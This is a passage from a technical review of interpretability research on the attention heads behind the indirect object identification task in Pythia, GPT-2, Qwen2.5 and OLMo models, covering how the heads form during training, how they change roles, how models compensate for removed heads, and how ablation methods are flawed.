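A larger problem is that a head can easily qualify as one of the known types. In GPT-2 small, the name movers have copy scores above 95%, and other heads average just under 20%, so a typical head might pass the 10% threshold. The copy suppression threshold has the same weakness. When McDougall and colleagues computed their score for every head in the last three layers of GPT-2 small, head 10.7 scored highest, but many heads that are not negative heads also scored above 50%. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be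 arbitrary, but argue that using the same ones throughout still allows a fair comparison between checkpoints.

In Pythia-160M, the output ratio rests on seven heads. These make up 5% of the model's heads and account for more than 70% of the direct effect, which is a substantial finding whatever we call them. The study does not list the heads for the larger models. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads, and a ratio of 70% would mean much less if it came from 200 of them than from 20.

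The evidence for S-inhibition heads is better, because each one had to pass the three-part test of the position signal, and a moderately high score was not enough. Heads that pass this test appear in the circuits of all the models from 160M to 2.8B, which suggests that the models share part of the computation as well as the types of heads. But the study does not report how strong the position signal is relative to the token signal, so we can't compare their relative strength with that in GPT-2 small.

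### One training run for each size

The comparison uses one training run per size, and all the models were trained in nearly the same way. Tigges and colleagues note that their results might therefore be specific to Pythia. They also traced the heads' roles and connections in detail only for IOI, and they expect that harder tasks might allow more varied solutions.

Even within this recipe, the random seed makes a large difference. He et al. studied ten training runs of Pythia-160M that differ only in seed. Each model preferred the right name in 91 to 99% of sentences. For each one, they looked for the smallest set of heads that carries the answer, using the same test and 90% threshold as in their GPT-2 experiments.

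| Heads needed to carry the answer | Training runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 (smallest set found) | 1 |

The best single head switched the answer on 99.4% of the sentence pairs in one run, but on only 23.6% in another. This test doesn't identify a head's role, because name movers and S-inhibition heads both write at END, so either could be in these sets.

With this much variation between seeds, we can't attribute the missing duplicate-token heads in Pythia-160M to its size. A different seed might produce them in Pythia-160M or leave Pythia-410M without them. General-purpose heads may be less sensitive to the seed, since heads that attend to the previous token developed in every run of Pythia-14M examined in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025).

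Later work on larger Pythia models neither clearly confirms nor refutes the account. Xu's ablations in Pythia 1B fit it least well, because removing the apparent name movers or the induction heads did little or no harm. But Xu's attention-based screen could have missed the heads that write the answer, and it did not look for duplicate-token heads. If duplicate-token heads detect the repeated name in Pythia 1B, as they may in any of the larger models, removing the induction heads would do little harm. That would still not explain why removing the previous-token heads did so much damage.

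Venkatesh tested Pythia-6.9B, a size at which Tigges and colleagues did not look for circuits, and two smaller models. In each model, Venkatesh removed heads one at a time and ranked them by how much damage each removal did on 20 sentences. Venkatesh then counted how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, before the logit difference fell by 80%.

| Model | Logit difference | Drop without the top head | Layer of the top head | Heads removed for an 80% drop |
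|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.290 | 0.108 | 8 of 12 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.408 | 0.231 | 12 of 24 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.546 | 0.250 | 16 of 32 | 3 |

The result for Pythia-160M fits the circuit above, which has two name movers and the helpful copy suppression head in layer 8. The task also seems to depend heavily on a few heads in Pythia-6.9B. But Venkatesh did not test what these heads attend to or write, so they could be name movers, S-inhibition heads or something else.

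The models' preference for the right name was also weak in this set-up. A logit difference of 0.546 makes the right name only about 1.7 times as probable as the wrong one. Xu measured a difference of 4.00 for Pythia 1B on other sentences. The heads that matter when the preference is this weak may differ from those that matter when it is strong.

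## When do the heads form, and do they keep their roles?

Pythia models of different sizes develop the IOI heads at about the same point in training. Copying develops before suppression in the three sizes where researchers have compared them. Not all the heads keep their roles. One early name mover in Pythia-160M stops copying names a tenth of the way through training, but the model still does the task as well as before. A list of the circuit's heads therefore describes a model at one checkpoint.

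### Timing across sizes and model families

Tigges and colleagues ran their circuit search at every checkpoint of the Pythia models up to 2.8B. At each checkpoint, they separately summed the copy, induction and copy-suppression scores of all heads in the circuit. One training step covers 2.1 million tokens.

In most models, induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name movers formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens in models of every size, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy suppression heads formed over the same period, but at varying speeds and strengths.

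Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned IOI fastest, while the larger 6.9B and 12B models had learning curves more like that of Pythia-160M. Tigges and colleagues suggest that there is a limit to how fast the necessary heads can form, but they did not search the 6.9B and 12B models for circuits, so this explanation is untested in them. They also raise the possibility that models learn common patterns before rare ones, which would explain why the Pythia models, all trained on the same text, learn the same things at similar times.

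The token counts do not carry over to other model families. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads through the training of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Xu counted a head if it gave the token after the earlier occurrence of the current token at least 50 times as much attention as it would under uniform attention. Pythia 1B had at least five such heads by 6 billion tokens. OLMo 1B had three by 23 billion and never reached five. OLMoE had five at its first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, so its heads could have formed much earlier. In all three models, induction heads appeared within about the first 2% of training. Xu did not track IOI itself.

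### An early preference for the wrong name

Before Pythia models learn to predict the indirect object ("Mary"), they favor the subject ("John"). In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured how often each model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject, where chance is 50%. The rate fell to 31.7% for Pythia-160M and 29.3% for Pythia-410M at step 2,000, and to 36.3% for Pythia-1B at step 1,000. Over the same period, Pythia-160M kept improving at predicting ordinary text.

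The dip recurred in nine further training runs of Pythia-160M, which varied the random seed, the order of the data or the initial weights. All nine fell below chance, to between 14.7% and 36.3%. The dip also occurred with new names and sentence templates, and in the 6.9B and 12B models, which fell to 32.3% and 42.0%.

At this stage, however, the models would rarely output either name. Pythia-160M gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and its top prediction was neither name on almost 99% of prompts.

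*Detection Without Suppression*, an abstract from the ICML 2026 machine learning conference, reports the dip in 15 training runs across two model families. It appears to come from the same project as Dahiya and Blondin's paper. They cite a preliminary version from a workshop at that conference, and the main figures nearly match, though the title they give is different. The two should therefore count as one result, not as a replication.

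According to the abstract, Pythia-160M's activations contained the information needed for the task during the dip. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, used the residual stream at S2 to classify names as repeated or new with 99% accuracy, while the model's accuracy on the task was 41%. But a probe on the untrained model, with random weights, reached about 89%, so training accounts for only a small part of the 99%. A probe can also detect information that doesn't affect the model's output. When Dahiya and Blondin removed the direction that best separated repeated from new names, accuracy fell from 31.7% to 29.0%. Removing more of it made the result worse, so that direction evidently did not cause the model to rank "John" higher.

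Patching gives clearer evidence. The researchers ran Pythia-160M on a sentence in which the second "John" was replaced by an unrelated name such as "Alice". They then copied the residual stream at that position in layers 3 to 5 into the run on the original sentence.

| Pythia-160M | Logit difference | After patching S2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2,000 | −0.753 | +0.200 | +0.953 |
| End of training | +3.790 | −0.333 | −4.123 |

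The same intervention helped early in training and did great damage later. The abstract gives almost the same figures for these changes, +0.94 and −4.13. A random vector of the same length had nearly the same effect as the patch at both stages, so the effect comes from losing the original contents of S2, not from gaining "Alice".

The abstract reports a control in which patching a different position changed the logit difference by 0.000. This result may have been guaranteed, because if the two sentences differ only at S2, their activations are identical at every earlier position and patching there does nothing. The random vectors in Dahiya and Blondin's study are a better control. Their effect changed sign only at S2. Both early and late, they raised the logit difference by about 2 at S1 and lowered it at the indirect object and S1+1.

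### Why copying before suppression favors John

A head that copies names without distinguishing between them tends to favor the name that appears more often. Suppose that, at END, such a head gives 0.2 of its attention to each mention of a name, and that each unit of attention adds 5 to the name's logit. "John" gains 2 from its two mentions and "Mary" gains 1, so the logit difference (Mary minus John) is −1. If the model later develops a head that lowers John's logit by 4, the difference becomes +3, even if the copying has not changed.

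To test the copying half of this account, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads whose removal would help the model during the dip. They found 21 such heads among the 144 in Pythia-160M. Replacing these heads' outputs at END with averages over sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804 on new names and templates. The corresponding gains were 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model. In a separate comparison on Pythia-160M, the selected heads produced a gain of 1.092, while 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers each produced a gain of at most 0.056.

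That result shows that the heads are harmful, but not that they copy. To test for copying, the researchers replaced the name the heads read at S1 with a different one, leaving the sentence itself unchanged. In Pythia-160M, this lowered John's logit by 2.0 and raised the substituted name's logit by 2.3, as expected if the heads copy the name they read.

They also tested whether repeating a name gives it an extra boost, and found that it does not. A name in both subject positions gained about 1.05 less than the sum of its gains from each position alone, as one would expect if the two mentions share a limited amount of attention.

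For the suppression half, the researchers took the head whose removal hurt performance most at the end of training and traced it back through training. In Pythia-160M, that head is 8.9, the helpful copy suppression head in the finished circuit. The last column shows how strongly its output points in the direction that raises John's logit, so negative values mean suppression.

| Training step | Tokens | Attention from END to S2 | Output toward "John" |
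|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 4.2 billion | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 0.85 | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 10.5 billion | 0.69 | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 0.93 | −6.22 |

The head was almost inactive when the model was most wrong and became active within the next thousand steps. To test whether this change could explain the recovery, Dahiya and Blondin copied the head's final weights into the step-2,000 model. The logit difference rose from −0.753 to +0.849, about 35% of the way to its final value. The same operation closed 68% of the gap in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Copying eight other heads closed at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by 16 left Pythia-160M below chance, so the head had to learn a different computation, not just strengthen its existing one.

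*Detection Without Suppression* describes the heads that form late as S-inhibition heads. This label may cover two roles, since head 8.9 attends to S2 as an S-inhibition head does but lowers John's logit directly. By the paper's measure, the late heads eventually contribute 10.8 times as much to the logit difference as the name movers, but they don't yet have large effects during the dip. Copying may still be important despite this ratio, because backup heads may replace the name movers.

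Some of the early copying heads become part of the finished circuit. Five of the 21 harmful heads in Pythia-160M are among the 14 circuit heads that Haklay and colleagues list, compared with about two expected by chance. The five are name movers 8.2 and 10.7, induction heads 4.6 and 4.11, and S-inhibition head 6.6. Dahiya and Blondin found that the 21 heads as a group eventually became useful in this model. A head that copies whatever name it attends to is harmful when it attends to "John", but becomes a name mover once other heads direct it to "Mary".

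### The same order in GPT-2 and OLMo

Dahiya and Blondin also examined two GPT-2 small models that Stanford researchers had trained independently of OpenAI. At step 1,500, both models gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one, with logit differences of −1.475 and −1.741. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the first MLP's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name, and removed the head that would matter most at the end of training.

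| Change in logit difference | First run, step 1,500 | First run, end | Second run, step 1,500 | Second run, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MLP output replaced | +1.123 | −4.081 | +1.472 | −4.607 |
| Most important later head removed | −0.002 | −1.928 | −0.002 | −1.506 |

In both runs, information about the repeated name hurt performance before the later head had any effect. That head was 10.10 in one run and 10.7 in the other. OpenAI's GPT-2 small also has a negative name mover at 10.7, but that head lowers the right answer's score, whereas removing 10.7 in this run hurts performance. The researchers call both 10.10 and 10.7 suppressing heads, though they report what such heads attend to and write only for Pythia. They chose the GPT-2 heads by how much removing them hurt performance, so a name mover or an S-inhibition head could also have qualified.

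The evidence from OLMo-1B is weaker. After 4 billion tokens, the model ranked the names correctly 43.7% of the time, with a logit difference of −0.220. Patching S2 raised that difference by 0.045, whereas the same patch at the end of training lowered it by 5.137. The effect changed sign as it did in Pythia, but the early effect was small and the researchers did not trace individual heads.

They leave open why copying develops first, but their experiments with small models suggest that the frequency of IOI-like text matters. They trained models on Wikipedia articles and replaced some of the text with sentences that followed the IOI pattern. Without these sentences, a model never learned the task. When the sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training text, accuracy on unfamiliar names dipped below chance and then recovered to about 90%. At 30% there was no dip, but final accuracy on unfamiliar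 names was only 76%. Copying is useful in many kinds of text, so a model may learn it long before it has seen enough exceptions to learn when not to copy. This would fit the idea that models learn common patterns first, but nobody has tested this explanation by changing Pythia's training data.

### Heads that change jobs

Tigges and colleagues found that head 4.6 in Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at 30 billion. Haklay and colleagues list it as an induction head at the end of training. The model's performance held throughout. Tigges and colleagues think other heads may have compensated, through the self-repair seen after ablations, but they did not test this.

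The work on the dip casts doubt on whether head 4.6, as a name mover, was copying the indirect object. After 4.2 billion tokens of training, it was one of the five heads that most strongly favored the subject over the indirect object. The copy score would not show this, because it does not measure where a head attends. Some of the name-mover behavior that emerged between 2 and 8 billion tokens may therefore have been heads copying the subject, "John".

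The set of induction heads also changes during training. Xu compared the heads that passed the induction test when the first ones appeared with those that passed it at the end of training. The Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the share of heads in either set that belong to both, was 0.33 in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE. In OLMo 1B the difference came entirely from new heads joining, while in the other two models some of the strongest early heads also dropped out.

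After a head dropped out, whether removing it still lowered accuracy depended on its new role. Three heads in Pythia 1B became attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text. Removing all three lowered accuracy on the induction test by 10.2 percentage points when they first formed, but had no harmful effect at the end of training. Two of OLMoE's strongest induction heads, 7.15 and 6.1, became duplicate-token heads. Removing 6.1 still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points at the end of training, a large share of the 4 to 5% accuracy the model had by then.

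This second kind of change matters for IOI because induction heads and duplicate-token heads can both signal to the S-inhibition heads which name is repeated. A head could therefore switch from one class to the other and still serve the same step of the circuit. Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads at its last checkpoint, but it may have had some earlier in training. However, Xu tested only random sequences, so no one has yet observed such a switch within an IOI circuit.

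Turnover is also common outside IOI. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) examines the heads that make a verb agree with its subject. No model studied had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and step 143,000. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports more role switching in middle layers on tasks about people's names than on tasks about places. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* reports that many heads that end up representing which task a prompt's examples demonstrate started as induction heads, with no cases of the reverse.

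### Comparing a circuit with its earlier versions

Tigges and colleagues used Jaccard similarity to measure how much whole circuits changed, counting both attention heads and MLPs. If two checkpoints have circuits of 40 components each and share 30, they have 50 distinct components between them and a similarity of 30/50, or 0.6. They compared each circuit with those from all earlier checkpoints and smoothed the results over time, so a value of 0.6 following one of 0.8 would become 0.7.

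Larger models had steadier circuits, with higher average similarity and fewer sudden drops. The circuits of the 70M and 160M models fluctuated most. In a separate comparison, the circuits grew more similar over training to their form at the final checkpoint, though components kept entering and leaving.

The difference between model sizes could partly reflect how much of each model its circuit covers, because circuits that include more of a model overlap more by chance, and Tigges and colleagues did not adjust for this. Circuits for many tasks also share MLPs, which could keep the similarity high while the attention heads change. So steadier circuits in larger models do not necessarily mean that their name movers keep the same role for longer.

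Changes in a head's role during training also complicate comparisons between models. Someone who compared Pythia-160M at 20 billion tokens with its final version would find head 4.6 copying names in one and acting as an induction head in the other, and might conclude that they were different models with different circuits. Comparing final checkpoints does not solve the problem, because training runs differ greatly in length. Pythia 1B stopped at 300 billion tokens, and the OLMo 1B that Xu studied stopped at about 3 trillion. Heads also vary between separate training runs of the same model. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) reports that heads in the middle layers are the least similar between retrained copies, and these layers include the S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

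The connections between types of head have been more stable than the roles of individual heads. Tigges and colleagues computed ratios for each step of the circuit and found no dramatic shifts as individual heads changed roles. They started only once all the types were present in the circuit, then checked every later checkpoint of Pythia-160M and about a third of those for the larger models. Their measurements therefore show that the circuit's organization lasts once formed, but do not cover the earlier period when copying heads were active without effective suppression.

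## Do roles split, spread or disappear as models grow?

Many heads copy names in the larger GPT-2 models, and no study has yet shown an IOI role disappearing as models grow. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small. With more heads available, a role could spread across several of them, each contributing less. It could also split into narrower roles, for example if some heads copied only names and others only colors. Or it could disappear, with no head filling it, because the model does that part of the task in another way.

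These outcomes should look different in an experiment. If a role has spread, many heads attend to the same words and write the same kind of output, and removing any one of them does little harm. If it has split, removing one set of heads hurts performance on some inputs, and removing another set hurts performance on others. If it has disappeared, a search finds no head that does the job. But a search can also miss a head that does the job, because other heads compensate when it is removed.

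### Movers in GPT-2 Large and XL

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* includes a preliminary look at GPT-2 Large, which has 720 heads, and GPT-2 XL. Merullo and colleagues used path patching to measure each head's direct effect on the output in two tasks, IOI and naming the color of an object, then compared the ten most important heads for each.

| | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL |
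|---|---|---|
| Top ten for IOI | 20.14, 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14, 27.17, 29.0, 30.10, 30.13, 32.18 | 28.22, 35.17, 36.17, 37.15, 38.12, 39.4, 39.9, 40.4, 41.9, 42.7 |
| Also in the top ten for colors | 21.8, 22.0, 23.13, 26.14, 27.17 | None |
| Reported as movers | The same five | 35.17, 36.17, 38.12, 39.4 |
| Reported as negative movers | None | 39.9 |

In XL the two lists share no heads, yet four of the IOI heads act as movers on both tasks and a fifth acts as a negative mover on both. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a larger model has more paths from input to output, so two tasks are less likely to depend on exactly the same heads even if they need the same kind of work.

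This looks more like spreading than splitting. XL's IOI movers also act as movers on the color task, although other heads matter more there. If XL had separate heads for names and colors, its IOI movers should not act as movers on that task.

The fall from five shared heads to none is weaker evidence than it seems, because ten heads are 1.4% of the heads in Large but only 0.8% of those in XL. If XL had 40 movers of nearly equal importance, all useful for both tasks, small differences would decide which ten ranked highest for each task, and the two lists would share only two or three heads on average. The 78% overlap in GPT-2 medium is not comparable with either figure, because it counted the top 2% of heads at each of three stages.

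In both models, the ten most important heads for IOI lie between a little over halfway and just under 90% of the way through the layers. The mover heads in GPT-2 medium also start a little over halfway through.

The analysis covers only direct effects on the output. Merullo and colleagues did not patch into the movers' queries in Large or XL, so they could not tell whether S-inhibition heads steer the movers there. They also did not look for the heads that detect the repeated name. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) lists five induction heads in Large: 16.0, 16.9, 17.4, 19.4 and 22.17. All but 22.17 come before the first head in the IOI top ten, but the list is not based on IOI, so these heads may or may not help with the task.

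### Circuit size in Pythia

Larger Pythia models also tend to have larger circuits. Tigges and colleagues studied models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and correlated model size with the number of heads and MLPs in each circuit, averaged over all checkpoints. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship, was 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, 0.9 for the greater-than task, and 0.6 for choosing between "he" and "she".

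Tigges and colleagues describe this as a diffusion of roles. In their view, more heads take on the same role as models grow, and heads do not necessarily become more specialized. The result for GPT-2 XL agrees with this view, but component counts can't establish it. The counts come from EAP-IG, which does not identify roles, so some of the additional components could be MLPs, or heads with roles that smaller models lack.

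The correlation itself is also uncertain. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 11% of the time. One of the six, Pythia-70M, does not learn IOI. The averages also include early checkpoints, whose circuits Tigges and colleagues consider generally not meaningful.

Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-160M but fewer heads, 128 compared with 144. The 1B model should have a small circuit for its size if roles spread because more heads are available, and a larger circuit than the 160M model if they spread because a model has more parameters. The study does not distinguish between these explanations.

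### Does grouped-query attention concentrate the circuit?

Venkatesh reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a different model family. A single ablation destroyed IOI performance in three Qwen2.5 models, while the Pythia models required two to five. Venkatesh attributes this to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not.

In standard attention, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads have separate queries but use the same keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. The attention output of head i is

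softmax(QᵢK_gᵀ / √d) V_g, with g = ⌊i / r⌋

Here Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each query and key vector, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The brackets mean rounding down, and r is the number of query heads that share one set of keys and values. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads and two sets of keys and values per layer, so r is 6. Heads 0 to 5 use one set, and heads 6 to 11 use the other. Heads that share a set can still attend to different words because their queries differ.

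Venkatesh ablated heads by setting their values to zero. In grouped-query attention, this affects every query head in the group.

| Model | Query heads that share a set | Layer of the top head | Logit difference before | After one ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7 of 14 | 23 (last) | 0.389 | −0.146 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6 of 12 | 0 (first) | 1.368 | −1.030 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 28 | 0 (first) | 0.791 | 0.082 |

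The two smaller models came to prefer the wrong name, and the 7B model lost about 90% of its preference for the right one. There are several problems with concluding from this that one head performs the role of all the name movers, which would be the opposite of spreading.

One ablation in Qwen2.5 removes six or seven query heads, which is half of a layer's attention in the two smaller models, so it is not equivalent to one ablation in Pythia. Qwen2.5 loses more query heads than Pythia, which loses two to five. The five top-scoring heads in each Qwen2.5 model also belong to a single group, so the ranking appears to count the same ablation five times.

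*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in ordinary attention. An existing GPT-2 implementation applied its ablation after the step that mixes the heads' outputs, so ablating "one head" removed a mixture of contributions from all of them.

The decisive heads in the 1.5B and 7B models also can't be name movers like those in GPT-2 small, because they are in layer 0, where no earlier head has written to the residual stream. Their query at END depends only on the token "to" and its position, so it contains no information about which name is repeated. A layer-0 head could still detect the repeat at S2, as head 0.1 does in GPT-2 small, but it could not select "Mary" at END.

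Results on factual recall suggest that these heads do something more general. Venkatesh asked the models to complete facts such as "The capital of France is", which has no repeated name to detect. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the second key-value set in layer 0, which the top-scoring IOI heads also use, reduced accuracy to 1.7%. In the 7B model, too, the top heads for IOI and for factual recall share a set. Much of the model therefore seems to depend on these sets.

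Setting values to zero, which Wang and colleagues avoided in GPT-2 small, may make this problem worse because it also removes a layer-0 head's average output. As a control, Venkatesh ablated a randomly chosen head from the middle layers, and this did no harm. The result shows that not every ablation breaks the model, but another key-value set in layer 0 would be a better control.

Some evidence also suggests that the head scores are imprecise. Venkatesh scored each head on 20 sentences but ran the full ablation curves on 500. For the top head in Qwen2.5-0.5B, the score is a drop of 0.772, but the values before and after ablation in the table imply a drop of 0.535. The corresponding figures are 1.860 and 2.398 for the 1.5B model, and 0.948 and 0.709 for the 7B model. The use of different sets of sentences is a likely reason for these gaps. The gaps are too small to change the conclusion that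 ablating one head destroys performance on the task, but they could change the ranking of less important heads.

A different method points to later layers. In *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, Khemais (2026) tested the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on five pairs of names. For each pair, Khemais swapped which person gave the item, then used activation patching to find up to six heads or MLPs that moved the answer from one sentence to the other. Head 25.9 appeared in all five circuits and head 19.6 in four. Four of the circuits recovered at least 96% of the difference between the two sentences, and the fifth recovered 67%.

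Both sentences in a pair need whatever general processing layer 0 provides, so patching between them mostly leaves that processing intact and identifies components that carry the difference in names. Ablation removes both the general processing and the information about names. Khemais did not test what heads 25.9 and 19.6 attend to or write, so we can't yet call them name movers or S-inhibition heads, and five pairs is a small sample. But the result makes it unlikely that the layer-0 heads select the name.

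Qwen2.5-0.5B is a better candidate for a concentrated name mover. Its decisive group is in the last layer, while its most important head for factual recall is in layer 4. Testing what the group's seven query heads attend to and copy would show whether they are name movers.

Even if the circuits in Qwen2.5 are more concentrated, grouped-query attention might not be the cause. As Venkatesh acknowledges, Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in their training data, tokenizer and training procedure. Isolating the effect would require training two models that differ only in whether they use grouped-query attention.

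### Two ways of copying

Induction heads are the clearest example of a split. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that large models have some heads that copy the next token and others that copy a whole word or name. The paper studied Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b.

The researchers built prompts in which a sequence repeats, then replaced the first copy with other tokens so that the model had nothing to copy from. Next, they restored one head's output from the intact prompt. If this made the next token in a random sequence more likely, they classed the head as a token copier. To find concept copiers, they ended the sequence with a multi-token term, such as "waxwing", which can split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They then checked whether restoring the head's output raised the probability of the term's second token before the model had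 produced the first. A head that does this probably carries information about the whole term.

The two rankings had little overlap. Token copiers tend to attend to the next token to be copied ("w"), while concept copiers tend to attend to the end of the word ("wing").

Ablations supported the distinction between concept copiers and token copiers. In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept copiers impaired translation and the production of synonyms and antonyms, but not the copying of random tokens. Removing the token copiers had the reverse effect. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either ablation, because it could copy them by either route. With 32 token copiers removed, it tended to paraphrase sentences it should have repeated word for word. The results were similar in Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b, but removing token copiers had a less clear effect in Pythia-6.9b.

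Feucht and colleagues did not test IOI, and we can't tell from standard IOI sentences whether its induction heads have split in this way. One type of head would attend to the next token and the other to the end of the next word, but in these sentences both are "went", which is a single token. The same problem affects name movers, because the usual test sentences use only single-token names. With names of several tokens, a mover that copies tokens should attend to the first token, and one that copies whole names should attend to the last.

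The study also doesn't show that the split appears as models grow, because all four of its models have about 7 or 8 billion parameters. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept copiers had been token copiers earlier in training, so one role may develop out of the other. The split is also incomplete, since head 11.2 in Llama-2-7b is the third-strongest token copier but attends to the ends of words as well.

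One head can also have two of the roles in the original circuit, even in a model larger than GPT-2 small. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* lists head 18.5 as an induction head in GPT-2 medium, and it is also one of that model's main movers for IOI.

In GPT-2 medium, negative mover 19.1 helps performance while other negative heads hurt it. This is the nearest thing to a split within the IOI circuit, but Pythia-160M also has both kinds of head, so the division does not require a larger model.

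### How self-repair can hide a role

To measure self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablated one, Rushing and Nanda compared a head's direct effect on the output with the damage from removing the head. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) applies the same idea to IOI:

change in logit difference ≈ −(direct effect of the head) + self-repair

If a head directly adds 2.0 to the logit difference but removing it lowers the difference by only 0.5, then self-repair makes up the other 1.5. A researcher who ranked heads by the effect of removing them would measure only a quarter of this head's direct contribution and might leave it out of the circuit.

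Rushing and Nanda measured how much later components compensate for the removal of each head in Pythia-1B, using a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest, so that they measured compensation for its actual function. Later components partly compensated for many heads in the later layers. This could help explain why Xu saw no loss of accuracy on IOI after removing Pythia-1B's apparent name movers, but partial compensation can't explain why accuracy rose slightly.

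Backup heads are especially easy to miss. Gong and colleagues recovered the eight backups in GPT-2 small with a score of 0.94 by removing the name movers first. When they instead ranked heads by the damage from removing each one alone, the score fell to 0.60, not far above chance. Someone who looked for backups in another model by removing one head at a time could easily conclude that it had none.

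The amount of repair also varies within a model. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports that fine-tuning on IOI sentences steadily increased self-repair for name mover 9.9 until the pattern changed abruptly. Removing the same head could therefore do much more damage in one model than in another.

Large models also compensate for ablated heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) examines retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the prompt, in GPT-2 XL. When ten of these heads were ablated, other parts of the model restored 0.97 logits of the lost preference for the right answer. About half of this (0.51) came from later components that increased their contribution, and some came from weaker suppression of the answer. These are not IOI results, but they suggest that single ablations could also understate the importance of mover heads in XL.

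Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backup heads switch on at all. Instead of deleting a signal, they varied its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it no longer favors either answer, and at −1 it favors the opposite answer. They found that a later component's contribution to the right answer often follows a straight line:

contribution = own + γλ

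A component with a negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it works against the signal. For example, a head with an own value of 0.2 and a γ of −0.5 contributes −0.3 in the normal model, slightly favoring the wrong answer, and 0.2 when the signal is removed. A researcher who compared only these two cases would think a backup had switched on, although the head followed the same rule in both.

In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that the method could test followed this rule, and all seven were counterweights. Ahmad and colleagues also found the pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on a task about true and false statements. In those models, 68 of 81 small units, such as single neurons, had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. The units were chosen because they write words related to truth or falsity, so the numbers don't show how common counterweights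 are overall. But the method can be used to look for backups in larger models without first knowing which heads to delete together.

Self-repair also complicates the comparison between Pythia and Qwen2.5. The decisive group in Qwen2.5-0.5B is in the last layer, so no later attention head can compensate for its loss. The top heads in the Pythia models are at or just past the middle of the network, with many layers after them. Some of the apparent concentration in Qwen2.5-0.5B may therefore come from where the heads are, rather than from how many heads perform the task.

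The opposite mistake is to infer a head's role from the damage caused by ablating it. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) describes a head that a Qwen model needs for calculations about time. The head's output contains readable information about the task, and restoring it undoes most of the damage from ablation. But moving that output to a different prompt produced no sign that the calculation moved with it. The score of the source prompt's answer rose, but it rose even more in a matched control.

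### Which roles have researchers found?

The table shows the IOI evidence for each role, with GPT-2 small as the reference. "Changed" means that at least some heads of this type affect the answer differently than in GPT-2 small. "Not tested" means that no study described so far used a method that could identify the role. Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5 are not in the table because the ablations in those models did not identify roles.

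| Role | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-160M | Pythia 410M to 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | Found | Found | Found | Found | Found |
| Negative mover or copy suppression | Changed | Not found in the top ten | Found | Changed | Changed |
| Backup name mover | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| S-inhibition | Found | Not tested | Not tested | Found | Found |
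| Duplicate-token | Found | Not tested | Not tested | Not found | Found |
| Induction | Found | Not tested | Not tested | Found | Found |
| Previous-token | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Found, but label in doubt | Important in 1B, role not traced |

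## Have the heads been found in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models?

Researchers have found IOI circuits in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but no published study appears to have identified name movers, S-inhibition heads and the other head classes in one of these models and then tested their roles on IOI. Most of the evidence comes from automated searches, which list the connections that matter for the task without showing what each head does. The few studies that test heads' roles mostly use other tasks or models.

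### How much of each model does the task need?

The broadest comparison is by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small and three newer models. With each method they built circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a model's edges to all of them, and measured faithfulness at each size. A method's score is its average distance from perfect faithfulness over the range of sizes, so 0 is best.

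| | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
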